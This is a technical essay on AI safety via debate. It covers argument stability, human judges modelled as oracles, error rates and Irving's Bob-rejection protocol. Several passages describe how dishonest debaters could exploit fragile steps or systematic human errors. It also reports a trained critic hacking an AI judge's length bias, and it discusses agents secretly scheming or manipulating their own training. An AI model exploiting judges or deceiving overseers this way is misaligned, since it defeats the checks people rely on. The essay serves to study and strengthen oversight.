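The lower bound applies to a particular tree of subclaims, so Alice may still be able to find a more stable argument for the same answer, but rearranging a fragile one is not enough. If a claim depends on 64 facts that must all be true, Alice can list them in one level with ρ = 64, or split the list in half six times with ρ = 2 at each level. Bob's chance of finding one false fact is the same either way, because 2⁶ = 64. In the earlier code-review example, ρ is 3 at both levels, so the protocol does no better than picking a leaf question at random.

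Engineers make computers reliable by adding redundancy, and threshold theorems show when redundancy can make an unstable computation stable. AISI asks whether similar theorems exist for arguments in natural language.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) proved that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each leaf claim. The construction uses majority voting, an idea von Neumann developed for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The proof relied on the original definition of stability and does not appear in the 2026 revision of the paper.

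A calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose a conclusion needs ten subclaims to hold, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one subclaim is wrong is 65%. Now suppose each subclaim is decided by the majority of nine pieces of evidence, each wrong 10% of the time. If these errors are also independent, the chance that any of the ten majorities is wrong falls below 1%.

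Voting does not help against someone who can choose where the errors go. Five false pieces of evidence behind one subclaim can overturn the conclusion. Checking one of the 90 pieces at random finds a false one with probability 5/90, so ρ has risen from 10 to 18. Chen and colleagues suggest that rephrasing a question or asking several people could make many tasks robust. By the same reasoning, these methods would protect a long conjunction against scattered mistakes but not against mistakes that all affect the same step.

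Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that this approach requires some reason to believe the evidence is independent. They ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. AISI warns that an AI system might present many pieces of evidence that seem independent but come from the same source, which would make people overconfident. It suggests that the right test of independence may differ between empirical evidence, such as large experimental databases, and conceptual arguments in philosophy or mathematics. It also asks whether debate itself could settle disputes about independence.

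A more powerful kind of redundancy spreads information across the whole argument. In complexity theory, Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* shows how to add this redundancy to any formal debate with a polynomial-time judge. In the resulting debate, if Alice's claim is false, Bob can ensure that the transcript differs in a constant fraction of places from any transcript that would let her win, so a few small changes cannot reverse the result.

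Drucker has the debaters encode their exchange with a method designed for noisy communication channels, which works even if an adversary corrupts nearly one eighth of the bits. A short additional debate settles whether they followed the encoding. Earlier methods had each debater repeat all the previous moves on every turn, so the length of the debate grew with the square of the original length. In Drucker's version, Alice also adds a proof that she won, and the judge then needs to read only a constant number of bits. The total length is close to the size of the circuit that implements the original judge.

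Drucker's result is an encouraging precedent because it shows that stability can require little overhead, but it depends on conditions that natural-language debates do not meet. His debaters have unlimited computing power, and his judge is a program whose every step can be inspected. It is also unclear what it would mean to encode a legal or scientific argument so that a false premise would cause visible errors throughout it.

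### Fragile steps and deliberate mistakes

Even an argument with plenty of evidence usually has some fragile steps. UK AISI gives the example of a debater who elaborates on a vague question and then presents several pieces of evidence, none of which matter if the elaboration is wrong. According to AISI, the 2025 theorems assumed that everyone, including Bob, knows which parts of the argument are fragile, which is unrealistic for debates in natural language.

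With the corrected definition, a few fragile steps increase the number of runs a debate needs but do not rule it out. Suppose Alice's argument about the 99 papers also depends on her having read the question correctly. Bob gives this extra subclaim a weight of 1, which raises ρ from about 3.9 to 4.9 and lowers the chance of finding an error at that level from 26% to 20%. If this happens at three levels, the debate needs about twice as many runs, and at ten levels about ten times as many. Alice must also be able to state the fragile step as a subclaim that she can answer and that further debate can reduce to something a person can judge.

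UK AISI suspects that the requirement could be weaker if debate only had to prevent deliberate mistakes, because strategically chosen mistakes do more harm than accidental ones. It lists formalizing this idea as an open problem.

Suppose that, in the example with the papers, Alice is wrong about each of her 66 papers 5% of the time. An adversary who arranges the errors can overturn the majority about 19% of the time, whereas the chance is less than one in ten million if the errors are independent accidents. The distinction hardly matters for a conjunction. If a conclusion requires ten subclaims that are each wrong 5% of the time, arranged errors overturn it 50% of the time and independent errors 40%. A theorem about deliberate mistakes could therefore greatly expand what debate can do with large bodies of evidence, but it would help little with long chains of reasoning.

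It is also hard to say which mistakes count as deliberate. Alice can deliberately make an obfuscated argument that contains a false statement without knowing which statement is false, so no individual statement in it is a lie in the usual sense. Training could blur the line further, because it reinforces accidental errors that win debates, and the model may then repeat them without having planned to deceive anyone. A useful definition of a deliberate mistake would have to cover both cases.

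### Whether real arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in areas such as empirical science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. They hope that the relevant problems can be divided into those that depend precisely on each step, such as mathematical proofs, and those that do not. Debaters could then prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

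Many practical questions do not fit neatly into either group. A review of 99 papers resembles a vote, but the result of a single new study usually depends on sound data, appropriate analysis and correct code. All three must hold, and a computer can formally check only some of them.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Barnes and Christiano's debates about physics, where honest arguments were often long and fragile. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes writes that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also objects that the original definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be right. The corrected definition allows these arguments but penalizes them through a higher ρ.

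Barnes thinks what matters is how quickly a debate reveals the dishonest side. That speed depends on both the stability of an argument and its length. Li and colleagues' ρ^d combines the two, so a very stable argument with many levels can take as much work as a fragile one with few.

Neither Brown-Cohen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measure ρ for any real argument, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of UK AISI's safety case sketch, proposes a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a correct proof that is not the one in the book, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau notes that it is unclear what independent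 evidence would look like here.

UK AISI proposes a more direct experiment in which researchers make small changes to the outputs of people or AI systems in an oversight protocol and see how the results change. Random changes would mainly show the effects of accidental errors. The argument about 66 of 99 papers would survive such changes almost every time, even though a dishonest debater could overturn it by being wrong about 17 papers. To estimate ρ, researchers would also need to search for the most damaging combinations of errors.

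## The human judge as an oracle

The protocols described so far settle disputes by asking a person a leaf question, and their proofs model that person as an oracle, H. Theorists call this black-box access, because a protocol can use H's answers but not the process that produces them. Each answer depends only on the question and chance, so asking again draws again from the same distribution. Li and colleagues' protocol makes the simpler assumption that the person always gives the same answer to the same question.

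### What the model leaves out

Suppose a reviewer is judging whether a library's documentation covers the behaviour that Alice relies on. By the hundredth question of the day, the reviewer may be skimming. A reviewer who has just found three outdated libraries may look harder at the fourth, so the order of the questions matters. Over several weeks, the reviewer also learns the codebase and may answer the same question differently. H cannot represent these effects because its answer depends only on the question.

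Including the missing context in the question, such as the surrounding code and the previous answers, solves part of the problem because H can then return different answers in different contexts. But Alice usually writes the subclaims, so she would choose the context as well as the wording. The debate can then influence the judge even though, in the formal model, the judge never reads the arguments that led to the leaf question. In the 2018 proposal the judge reads the whole exchange, which gives the debaters many more opportunities to sway the answer.

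Fatigue and learning are harder to include because they depend on what the person did in other debates. If people's answers drift over the day, Alice has no single probability to predict in doubly-efficient debate.

The model also cannot represent mistakes by the judge, because it defines correctness by the oracle's own answers. Calling a leaf answer wrong requires a separate standard, such as what most qualified people would say after careful thought.

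### Why theorists keep it

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving compare their aim to that of cryptography, which proves guarantees under clearly stated assumptions that should also match how systems behave in practice. Modeling the human judge as an oracle suits this aim because it requires almost no assumptions about psychology. The proof holds relative to people's answers even if those answers are biased, inconsistent from one question to the next, or impossible to explain.

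*Affine Relativization* describes a statement as relativising if its truth does not change when ordinary computers gain access to an arbitrary oracle. According to Chen and colleagues, UK AISI's alignment team holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb for human judges and does not apply where a program, such as a proof checker, can do the judging.

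The rule excludes IP = PSPACE, a famous result in complexity theory showing that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The proof turns logical formulas into arithmetic ones. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The arithmetic formulas also have values at other numbers, and two different formulas of low degree agree at only a few points. So a judge who compares them at one random point will almost certainly notice if the prover has substituted a false one.

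Suppose a reviewer approves a code change when its documentation is accurate (x = 1) and production runs the right version (y = 1). A program that computes xy returns 15 when x is 3 and y is 5. But nobody can ask a reviewer about documentation whose accuracy is 3, and if the reviewer gave a number, it would probably not fit the other answers. The judge therefore can't do the random check, and the proof fails. With a randomly chosen oracle, there are PSPACE problems whose answers no single prover can prove to a fast judge.

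Debate avoids this difficulty because the judge asks only about statements the debaters have made. The formula ∃x ∀y J(q, x, y) = 1 describes the same game whether J is an ordinary program or one that consults people. The second debater replaces the algebra used in the single-prover proof, and this is one of the main theoretical reasons for having two AI systems rather than one.

Relativising doesn't make a protocol safe. A proof that works for every oracle covers every possible pattern of answers to individual questions, but it doesn't cover a person whose answers depend on earlier questions. The proof also assumes the debaters can query the same oracle. In practice they have only a learned model of human judgment, which may be least accurate on the unusual questions that debates produce.

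### Counting what the judge reads

If a protocol can learn about human judgment only by asking, the number of questions is a natural measure of how much human effort it needs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study a related measure, which they call debate query complexity (DQC), in *Debate is efficient with your time*. For a yes-or-no function f of n input bits, DQC(f) is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate transcript together, to always reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. The transcript can be any length.

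Their main tool is a simple form of cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes f. Alice claims that the output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her calculation, points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or points to the output gate if she has written 1 there. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the value of that gate and its two inputs. This gives

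DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits. If Alice's final answer is wrong, Bob can find a wrong gate by redoing the calculation, as in doubly-efficient debate. Alice commits to every value before Bob replies, so this version does not need the saved copy of Alice that Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination uses.

The same method can compress any debate with a polynomial-time judge. After the original debate ends, Alice writes out the original judge's computation and Bob points to an error in it. The new judge checks one step instead of running the whole program. A program of polynomial size has at most nᵃ gates for some fixed a, so the new judge reads at most a·log₂ n + 3 bits.

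Conversely, a judge who reads only a·log₂ n bits, for a constant a, can reach at most about nᵃ positions across all possible debates. The debaters can skip every round that the judge would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length, and a lookup table of polynomial size can describe the judge. Together, the two arguments show that the functions with DQC of order log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input size.

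The judge cannot manage with many fewer queries, because each bit the judge reads at most doubles the number of positions that can affect the verdict. A function that depends on all n input bits therefore needs at least log₂ n queries. Allowing the judge to choose queries at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three queries.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a million-bit input, for which they say a judge needs only about 20 queries however complex the problem is. But 20 is the lower limit, log₂ n. Their upper bound is 43 queries for a judge whose program has n² gates and 63 for one with n³ gates. These numbers are still small, but they grow with the complexity of the judge's program.

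The theorem also counts bits rather than judgments. Most of the 23 bits in the earlier example are the address of a gate, which a computer could look up, and the judge only has to decide whether one output follows from two inputs. If some gates represented human answers, the judge might have to read a whole leaf question and put it to a person. If that person always answered the same question the same way, this could still take just one human judgment, as in doubly-efficient debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how human judgments affect the query budget in general. They also ask what happens when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, since Alice cannot write out the steps of such a judge.

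Two further assumptions limit how far the result applies in practice. First, the debaters are all-powerful. They need to be to find winning moves in a general PSPACE debate, although debaters who can evaluate a particular circuit can handle cross-examination of that circuit. Second, the judge never misreads a bit or misapplies the rules.

Exactness matters more when there are few queries, because each answer then carries more weight. Suppose people answer each question wrongly 1% of the time, independently, and a conclusion rests on a majority of 99 papers, 66 of which really support it. If people assess all 99 papers, their mistakes will almost never change the majority. If a debate ends with one person assessing one paper, that person's mistake will decide the outcome 1% of the time.

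A debate that asks the human judge about only a few steps can be more accurate than having people check every step. Suppose a true conclusion needs 1,000 steps to be right, and people have a 1% chance of misjudging each one. People who check every step will almost certainly reject at least one by mistake, while a debate that checks only one step goes wrong 1% of the time. Checking few steps therefore improves accuracy when the full computation has no redundancy, but reduces it when redundancy would have absorbed the errors.

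### When people sometimes answer wrongly

Many protocols reduce one kind of error by repeating the debate, which gives the other kind more chances to occur. In the earlier example of Li and colleagues' protocol, with ρ = 4 and three levels, the judge runs 191 debates and rejects Alice's answer after a single loss.

That rule fails if people have an independent 1% chance of answering each question wrongly, because an honest Alice then loses at least once about 85% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁹¹). These figures and the ones below are illustrative, not measured.

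If each leaf question gets only one answer, the judge has to compare loss rates instead. An honest Alice loses 1% of her debates. A dishonest Alice reaches a false leaf claim at least once in 64 debates, and people contradict that claim 99% of the time. She also loses 1% of her other debates by accident, so she loses at least 2.5% overall. To tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the judge needs about 770 debates and should reject Alice if she loses 13 or more.

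With more levels, this method quickly becomes impractical. The gap between the two loss rates shrinks in proportion to ρ^-d, and the number of debates needed to detect a small gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so it grows roughly as ρ^2d rather than ρ^d. At six levels, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates and a dishonest one may lose only 1.024%. The judge would also have to know the human error rate to within about 0.02 percentage points.

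Asking for second opinions requires far fewer human answers. Suppose the judge asks two more people whenever someone contradicts Alice, and she loses only if most of the three disagree with her. An honest Alice then has less than a 4% chance of losing any of 191 debates. A dishonest Alice gains almost nothing, because people usually confirm a real error. The table compares the number of human answers each rule needs when Alice is honest, with error probabilities of roughly 5% or less.

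| Rule for rejecting Alice | Three levels | Six levels |
|---|---|---|
| People never err; reject after one loss | 191 | 12,270 |
| People err 1% of the time; compare loss rates | About 770 | About 1.9 million |
| People err 1% of the time; get two more opinions on a contradiction (six more at six levels) | About 195 | About 13,000 |

Independent random errors are therefore manageable if the protocol handles them at the leaf and not only by repeating whole debates. This depends on each new opinion being an independent draw from H. If people tend to make the same mistake on the same question, second opinions will repeat it.

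Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a similar trade-off for a person who reviews one model's answer without an opposing debater. They separate how informative a check is from how reliably a person carries it out. Suppose a properly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person executes it properly with probability at least c, whatever has happened earlier in the review. The check then passes a false claim with probability at most

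1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying these values over several checks gives an upper bound on the chance of accepting a false claim. A true claim is accepted only if the model responds adequately and the person checks correctly every time, so its guaranteed chance of acceptance falls with each additional check.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' numerical examples, q is 20%, the model always responds adequately, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per check. The aim is to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Reviews of two to eleven checks meet both targets. One check provides too little evidence, and twelve give a true claim too many chances to be wrongly rejected.

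They also model how effort, expertise and the difficulty of each check affect reliability. In another example, a person verifies the product of two matrices. A person who multiplies the matrices directly is assumed to get the right answer only 93.8% of the time, so they could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five smaller randomised checks with the same total effort lower this limit to 3.3%, while a correct product still passes at least 91% of the time.

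Unlike the oracle model, this framework can represent fatigue, but its users must supply the numbers. If Zhang and colleagues halved the mental load they assume for direct multiplication, that method would also meet both targets. Their simulations used language models in both roles, so the results don't estimate human reliability.

### Assuming more about the computation or the judge

One way to get past the ρ^d lower bound is to assume more about the judge. Chen and colleagues explore assumptions about both the judge and the computation because they want to do without a second debater. They object that debate requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which must be truthful.

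Their first approach is for robust computations, whose results survive errors in up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. In the simplest version, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot change any entry later.
3. It proves cryptographically that the computation gives the claimed result if it uses the answers on the list.
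4. The verifier picks some entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
5. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the result if any answer differs.

If ε is 1%, the result can be false only if more than 1% of the answers on the list are wrong. Checking 299 random entries would then find a wrong answer at least 95% of the time, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. This guarantee holds only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues have another version that holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more rounds and more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

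Random human error causes the same problem here as in repeated debates. If people err 1% of the time, an honest prover would pass all 299 checks only about 5% of the time, so the verifier would again need second opinions.

The protocol also requires the prover to carry out the full computation, including every human judgment or an accurate prediction of it. Like doubly-efficient debate, the protocol cannot help with arguments too long to write out. The verifier must have a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that people do not know how to specify, including many for which debate seems most useful.

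They argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgment because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could change is not very meaningful. This is a reasonable standard for surveys of evidence, but it conflicts with their opening example of an AI system that writes a legal contract, where they say the verifier needs to know that every passage is correct. If one bad clause among 1,000 makes the contract unacceptable, a single changed answer reverses the verdict, and random checks will usually miss the bad clause.

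Uniform checks are also poor at finding an error in a single fragile step. If the argument about 99 papers depends on Alice's reading of the question, a uniform check of the 100 entries finds a mistake in that reading only 1% of the time, compared with at least 20% for Li and colleagues' weighted check. But the two protocols are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues let Alice break down the problem during the debate, while Chen and colleagues fix the computation in advance.

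Their second approach drops robustness and assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to a polynomial G that passes through all the questions and a polynomial F that passes through all the answers. The verifier picks a random number u and checks that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u). If any answer on the list is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial at almost every point, so one query is enough.

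That query is almost never a real question, though. G(u) is a random point in the extended number system, like the documentation with an accuracy of 3, and Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the oracle can answer at such points. Even for a database, the value at one of these points generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy has to calculate it. A person has no stored table of answers to calculate it from.

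A trained model that stands in for the human judge might come closer to meeting this condition. Chen and colleagues describe their polynomial protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. If such a model predicted human answers, its code would be available to inspect, and algebraic methods might apply to it. But the proof would then be about the model's predictions rather than people's actual answers, and training a prover against the model would reward it for finding questions where the two differ.

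## Human errors that repeat and occur together

Second opinions remove random errors, but they help only if most people would get the question right. Suppose 70% of reviewers wrongly believe that a library returns its results in sorted order, because older versions did. A majority vote makes this systematic error worse, since one reviewer is wrong 70% of the time but a majority vote of 99 reviewers is wrong more than 99.99% of the time. Known biases can have the same effect. Even trained judges are prone to anchoring and hindsight bias, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

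Errors on different questions can also occur together. Suppose a person judges whether each of 99 papers supports a statistical assumption, and all 99 judgments rely on the belief that a popular software package calculates error bars correctly. This belief has a 5% chance of being false, in which case every judgment is wrong. Otherwise, each judgment has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Overall, each judgment has a 14.5% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that most of the 99 judgments are wrong would be less than one in a trillion. Because the judgments share a belief, the chance is 5%, and it would be the same with 999 papers.

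In the oracle model, H makes a systematic error on a question when H favors the wrong answer. A false belief can make H favor the wrong answer on many questions at once, and the protocol's designers do not know which ones.

Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on how closely one examines it. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, points out that people err more when tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their errors in a predictable direction. A commenter on UK AISI's research agenda asks whether any error would still count as random in a detailed enough model of a person. The important question for debate is whether a debater can predict the error. If reviewers get careless late in the day, their errors are mostly noise when debates reach them at random times, but a debater who can influence the timing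 can exploit them.

In Buhl and colleagues' safety case, a trained model stands in for the human judge. They therefore have to limit both the systematic error in people's judgments and the model's systematic departures from those judgments. They suggest trial debates as evidence that people's systematic error is low enough, but they do not know how low systematic error must be.

### A limit on errors in unknown places

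Irving's May 2025 post offers a way to define such a level. He starts with a computation that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones, but is unsafe with real people. He then assumes that

Pr[H is wrong on x] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ,

where μ is a distribution over questions and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The assumption limits how many errors there are without saying where they are. If developers already know that people are unreliable on some topic, they can deal with that separately. Irving wants an assumption that is plausible in advance, that experiments can check and that leads to good protocols.

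His protocol, which he calls Bob rejection, adds three rules to a debate:

1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks some of the possible questions.
2. The marked questions can have a total probability of at most ε under μ.
3. If the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice defends a wrong answer and the assumption about people is true, Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. The computation then runs as if people made no errors, and Alice loses. But Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones, so an honest Alice needs an argument that still holds after any changes he is allowed to make. Irving states that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

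In the example where 66 of 99 papers support Alice, suppose μ picks one of the 99 at random. Bob has to reverse 17 answers to change the majority, so Alice's argument holds as long as ε is below 17/99, or about 17%. If only 50 papers support her, one reversal is enough, and the argument fails once ε reaches about 1%.

This requirement resembles stability, but a low ρ does not guarantee it. When Alice says that a code change is not ready because of one particular bug, ρ is only 1, but people may still be systematically wrong about this kind of bug. Li and colleagues assume that this problem does not occur. Under Bob rejection, Alice would lose as soon as Bob could mark the question about the bug.

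In a reply about its agenda, UK AISI describes a version of debate that reports uncertainty whenever some ε-fraction of errors could reverse the answer. It could do this by running the debate twice, with the debater Alice defending "yes" and then "no". If she cannot win either debate, the human answers are not reliable enough to settle the question.

### Which questions the limit covers

Irving calls his protocol misleading as stated because it leaves μ, the distribution over questions, unspecified. Candidates include the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive and the induced distribution of leaf questions that trained debaters send them.

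Suppose 1% of natural code-review questions are about concurrency (programs that do several things at once), and people answer these wrongly and all the others correctly. In an ordinary debate, training rewards Alice for winning, so she may learn to make every argument depend on concurrency. Every leaf question would then be about concurrency, and people would answer all of them wrongly, even though the assumption that they are wrong about only 1% of natural questions still holds.

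Some evidence suggests that training pushes debaters this way, at least with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training on feedback from an AI judge. In its preliminary experiments, an unrestricted critic soon dominated the game by writing long outputs that exploited the judge's bias toward length. The paper describes hacking the judge as the default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols, unless developers restrict the players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for the similar risk that AI systems learn to exploit the biases of human judges.

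Irving concludes that a low error rate on natural questions is not enough for safety. Bob rejection would fix the concurrency example in one sense, because Bob could mark all concurrency questions and correct the answers. But he could also overwrite the answers that people got right. If debates produce questions that people rarely meet elsewhere, he could mark everything that looks like a debate question and stay within the limit. With this choice of μ, the protocol would be safe but useless, because an honest Alice could never win with an argument that depends on human answers.

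The induced distribution has the advantage that developers can observe it by running the trained debaters. But the limit on errors is still an assumption, and a less plausible one, because training may favor the questions that people get wrong. The distribution also changes as the debaters learn, so an error rate measured early in training may not hold later.

The number of debates μ covers also matters. Suppose it covers 10,000 literature reviews, each with 99 separate questions, and every question is equally likely. If ε is 1%, Bob can mark 9,900 questions, which is every question in 100 reviews. He needs to mark only the 99 in the review under debate, so Alice loses even if all 99 papers support her.

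| Questions that μ covers | What must be true if ε is 1% | What Bob can overwrite in one review |
|---|---|---|
| Those people normally receive | People are wrong on at most 1% of ordinary questions | Everything, if review questions are rare enough among ordinary ones |
| Those from all 10,000 reviews | People are wrong on at most 9,900 of the 990,000 questions | All 99 answers |
| Those from a single review | People make no mistakes in that review | Nothing |

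Narrowing μ therefore limits Bob's power, which is too great under a broad μ, but it makes the assumption harder to believe because people must then be reliable on every topic. Raising ε to 10% for a single review would allow nine mistakes, too few to overturn a 66-paper majority. But a single false belief behind all 99 judgments would still violate the assumption.

Computer engineer Wei Dai raised the problem with a broad μ in a comment on Irving's post. He imagined replacing the human oracle with a halting oracle, which correctly determines whether any program will eventually stop. No ordinary program can do this for every program. Suppose the debate is about whether a program T stops, and μ is uniform over all programs. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to T, so Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about all the relevant ones. Alice can then win only if she can prove the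 answer without the oracle. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and he asked whether Bob really chooses his classifier after seeing the question.

Irving's reply does not address the analogy. In the more detailed version of his protocol, Bob sees the question first, so Dai's objection applies. The objection would be much weaker if Bob had to choose his marks before seeing the question. In the example with 10,000 reviews, he needs 17 marks to overturn a majority of 66 papers, so his 9,900 marks could overturn at most 582 reviews. An honest Alice would win the other 94%. Bob could still mark every question that people really get wrong, so the protection against wrong answers would remain. But he would have to predict human errors on every topic in advance, which makes his job much harder.

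### Replacing the list with a snapshot

Even with a suitable μ, Bob cannot write down his classifier. There are about 10³⁰ possible questions of 100 bits, and a full list would need a mark for each. Irving borrows a solution from cross-examination, which uses saved copies of a debater:

1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff.
3. To find out whether a question is marked, the protocol asks Cliff whether he rejects it. It resets him to his saved state each time, so his answers cannot depend on what he was asked before.
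4. The protocol draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff does not reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Alice and Bob both act after the snapshot, so they can anticipate what Cliff will reject. Checking his rejection rate takes no human time, and 10,000 samples would be enough to estimate a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. However, the protocol must draw questions from μ, which is easy for the induced distribution but may be impossible for the natural one.

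Irving considers the design unfinished because Cliff may have to work out too much in advance. If people are likely to be wrong about a question ten levels down, Cliff has to recognize this before anyone knows whether the debate will reach that question. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but does not know how.

Bob can't just divide his allowance between branches, because different branches can lead to the same question. In code review, for example, whether the documentation applies and whether a known bug is present may both depend on which library version production runs. If Bob decides about each branch separately, he might accept the human answer to that question in one branch and reject it in the other, which would make the classifier inconsistent.

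If Bob has limited computing power, he can mark only sets of questions that have an efficient description. "All questions about concurrency" may be such a set, but a set of errors scattered without a recognizable pattern is not. Scattered errors could be less dangerous because a computationally limited Alice may also have trouble finding them, but no theorem establishes this for Irving's protocol. Irving suspects that something meaningful would still hold, though he is not confident. UK AISI lists a related open problem, how to let the estimator in prover-estimator debate block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

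### Choosing ε without an answer key

Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment. Many of the questions that debate is meant to help with have no known correct answers to compare with people's answers.

In UK AISI's copy of the exchange, Irving gives two replies. The first is that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and time. If developers also know μ, which Irving says is hard to know, they can compare these answers with ordinary ones to learn something about ε.

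Estimating ε by comparing ordinary reviewers' answers with an expert team's misses any error that both groups make. Suppose ordinary reviewers are wrong about 3% of questions, and the expert team corrects a third of those errors while making no new ones. The two groups then disagree on only 1% of questions. If developers set ε to 1%, Bob cannot correct all the real errors, and the guarantee fails. The method therefore tends to underestimate ε, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

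More expertise does not always help, either. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Consulting more physicists would probably have confirmed the mistake. Physicists abandoned the idea only after new experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity.

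Irving's second reply is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving admits this "isn't amazing" but expects developers to have the same option for many safety settings that reduce a system's capabilities.

This procedure gives as much protection as the task allows, but it measures how many errors the arguments can tolerate, not how many errors people make. If people are wrong about 5% of questions and progress stops when ε exceeds 2%, developers will choose an ε of 2% or less, and Irving's assumption will be false. That value may still block some errors, but it can't support a claim that the system is safe.

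The two replies are more convincing together. Suppose expert teams find errors in 1% of answers, while the task can tolerate an ε of 20%. The assumption then fails only if more than 19 errors go undetected for every one detected. Such a large gap between the detected and tolerable error rates would be evidence for safety, though not proof. If the task could tolerate only 2%, one undetected error for every detected one would be enough to reach the limit.

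Chen and colleagues' protocol for robust computations uses an error margin to tolerate false answers from the prover, but the margin could cover human errors too. It applies only to the questions asked about one particular input, so errors allowed across thousands of topics can't all fall on a single one. Suppose a result stays correct when 2% of its answers are wrong, the questions are fixed in advance, and people are systematically wrong on 1% of them. The verifier then has to rule out false answers from the prover in more than the remaining 1%. For 95% confidence, this takes 299 random checks, compared with 149 if people made no systematic errors. As with a narrow μ in Irving's protocol, the calculation works only if people are reliable on each individual task.

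### Combining evidence that shares a flaw

Irving's assumption treats each human answer as right or wrong. Many real conclusions combine uncertain judgments. People can assess each piece of evidence correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

Bowkis and colleagues, all at UK AISI, study this problem in plans to have AI agents do alignment research. Under these plans, agents and people investigate whether the next generation of agents is safe, then combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which is the probability that the new agent is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents are not sabotaging the work and examine what could still go wrong.

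In one example, ten papers each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, the risk is much higher.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is initially 50% likely to be scheming and that the theory the papers share has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the theory is right, each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result for a safe agent and a 30% chance for a scheming one. If the theory is wrong, the chance is 90% for both. Overall, a single paper is reassuring 90% of the time for a safe agent and 36% of the time for a scheming one, so one reassuring paper multiplies the odds against scheming by 2.5.

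Multiplying the right weight for one paper across ten papers gives odds of about 9,500 to 1 against scheming. The correct odds are only about 10 to 1, which leaves a 9% chance that the agent is scheming, because if the theory is wrong, ten reassuring papers are just as likely for a scheming agent as for a safe one. Further papers based on the same theory can't raise the odds above 10 to 1.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlated errors. AI agents may share weights, training data and the biases of the same reward model. Human reviewers may share biases. The research may also rely on common methods and assumptions. Training makes this worse by optimizing the agents' work for human approval, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

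Checking papers in pairs for shared flaws can miss errors that occur together in larger groups. Suppose three risk estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low, but the number that are too high is always zero or two. Any two of the estimates are independent, so someone who checked every pair might conclude that all three are. They would then put the chance that all three are too low at one in eight, when it is actually one in four. The pattern of errors can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible could become unreliable at once.

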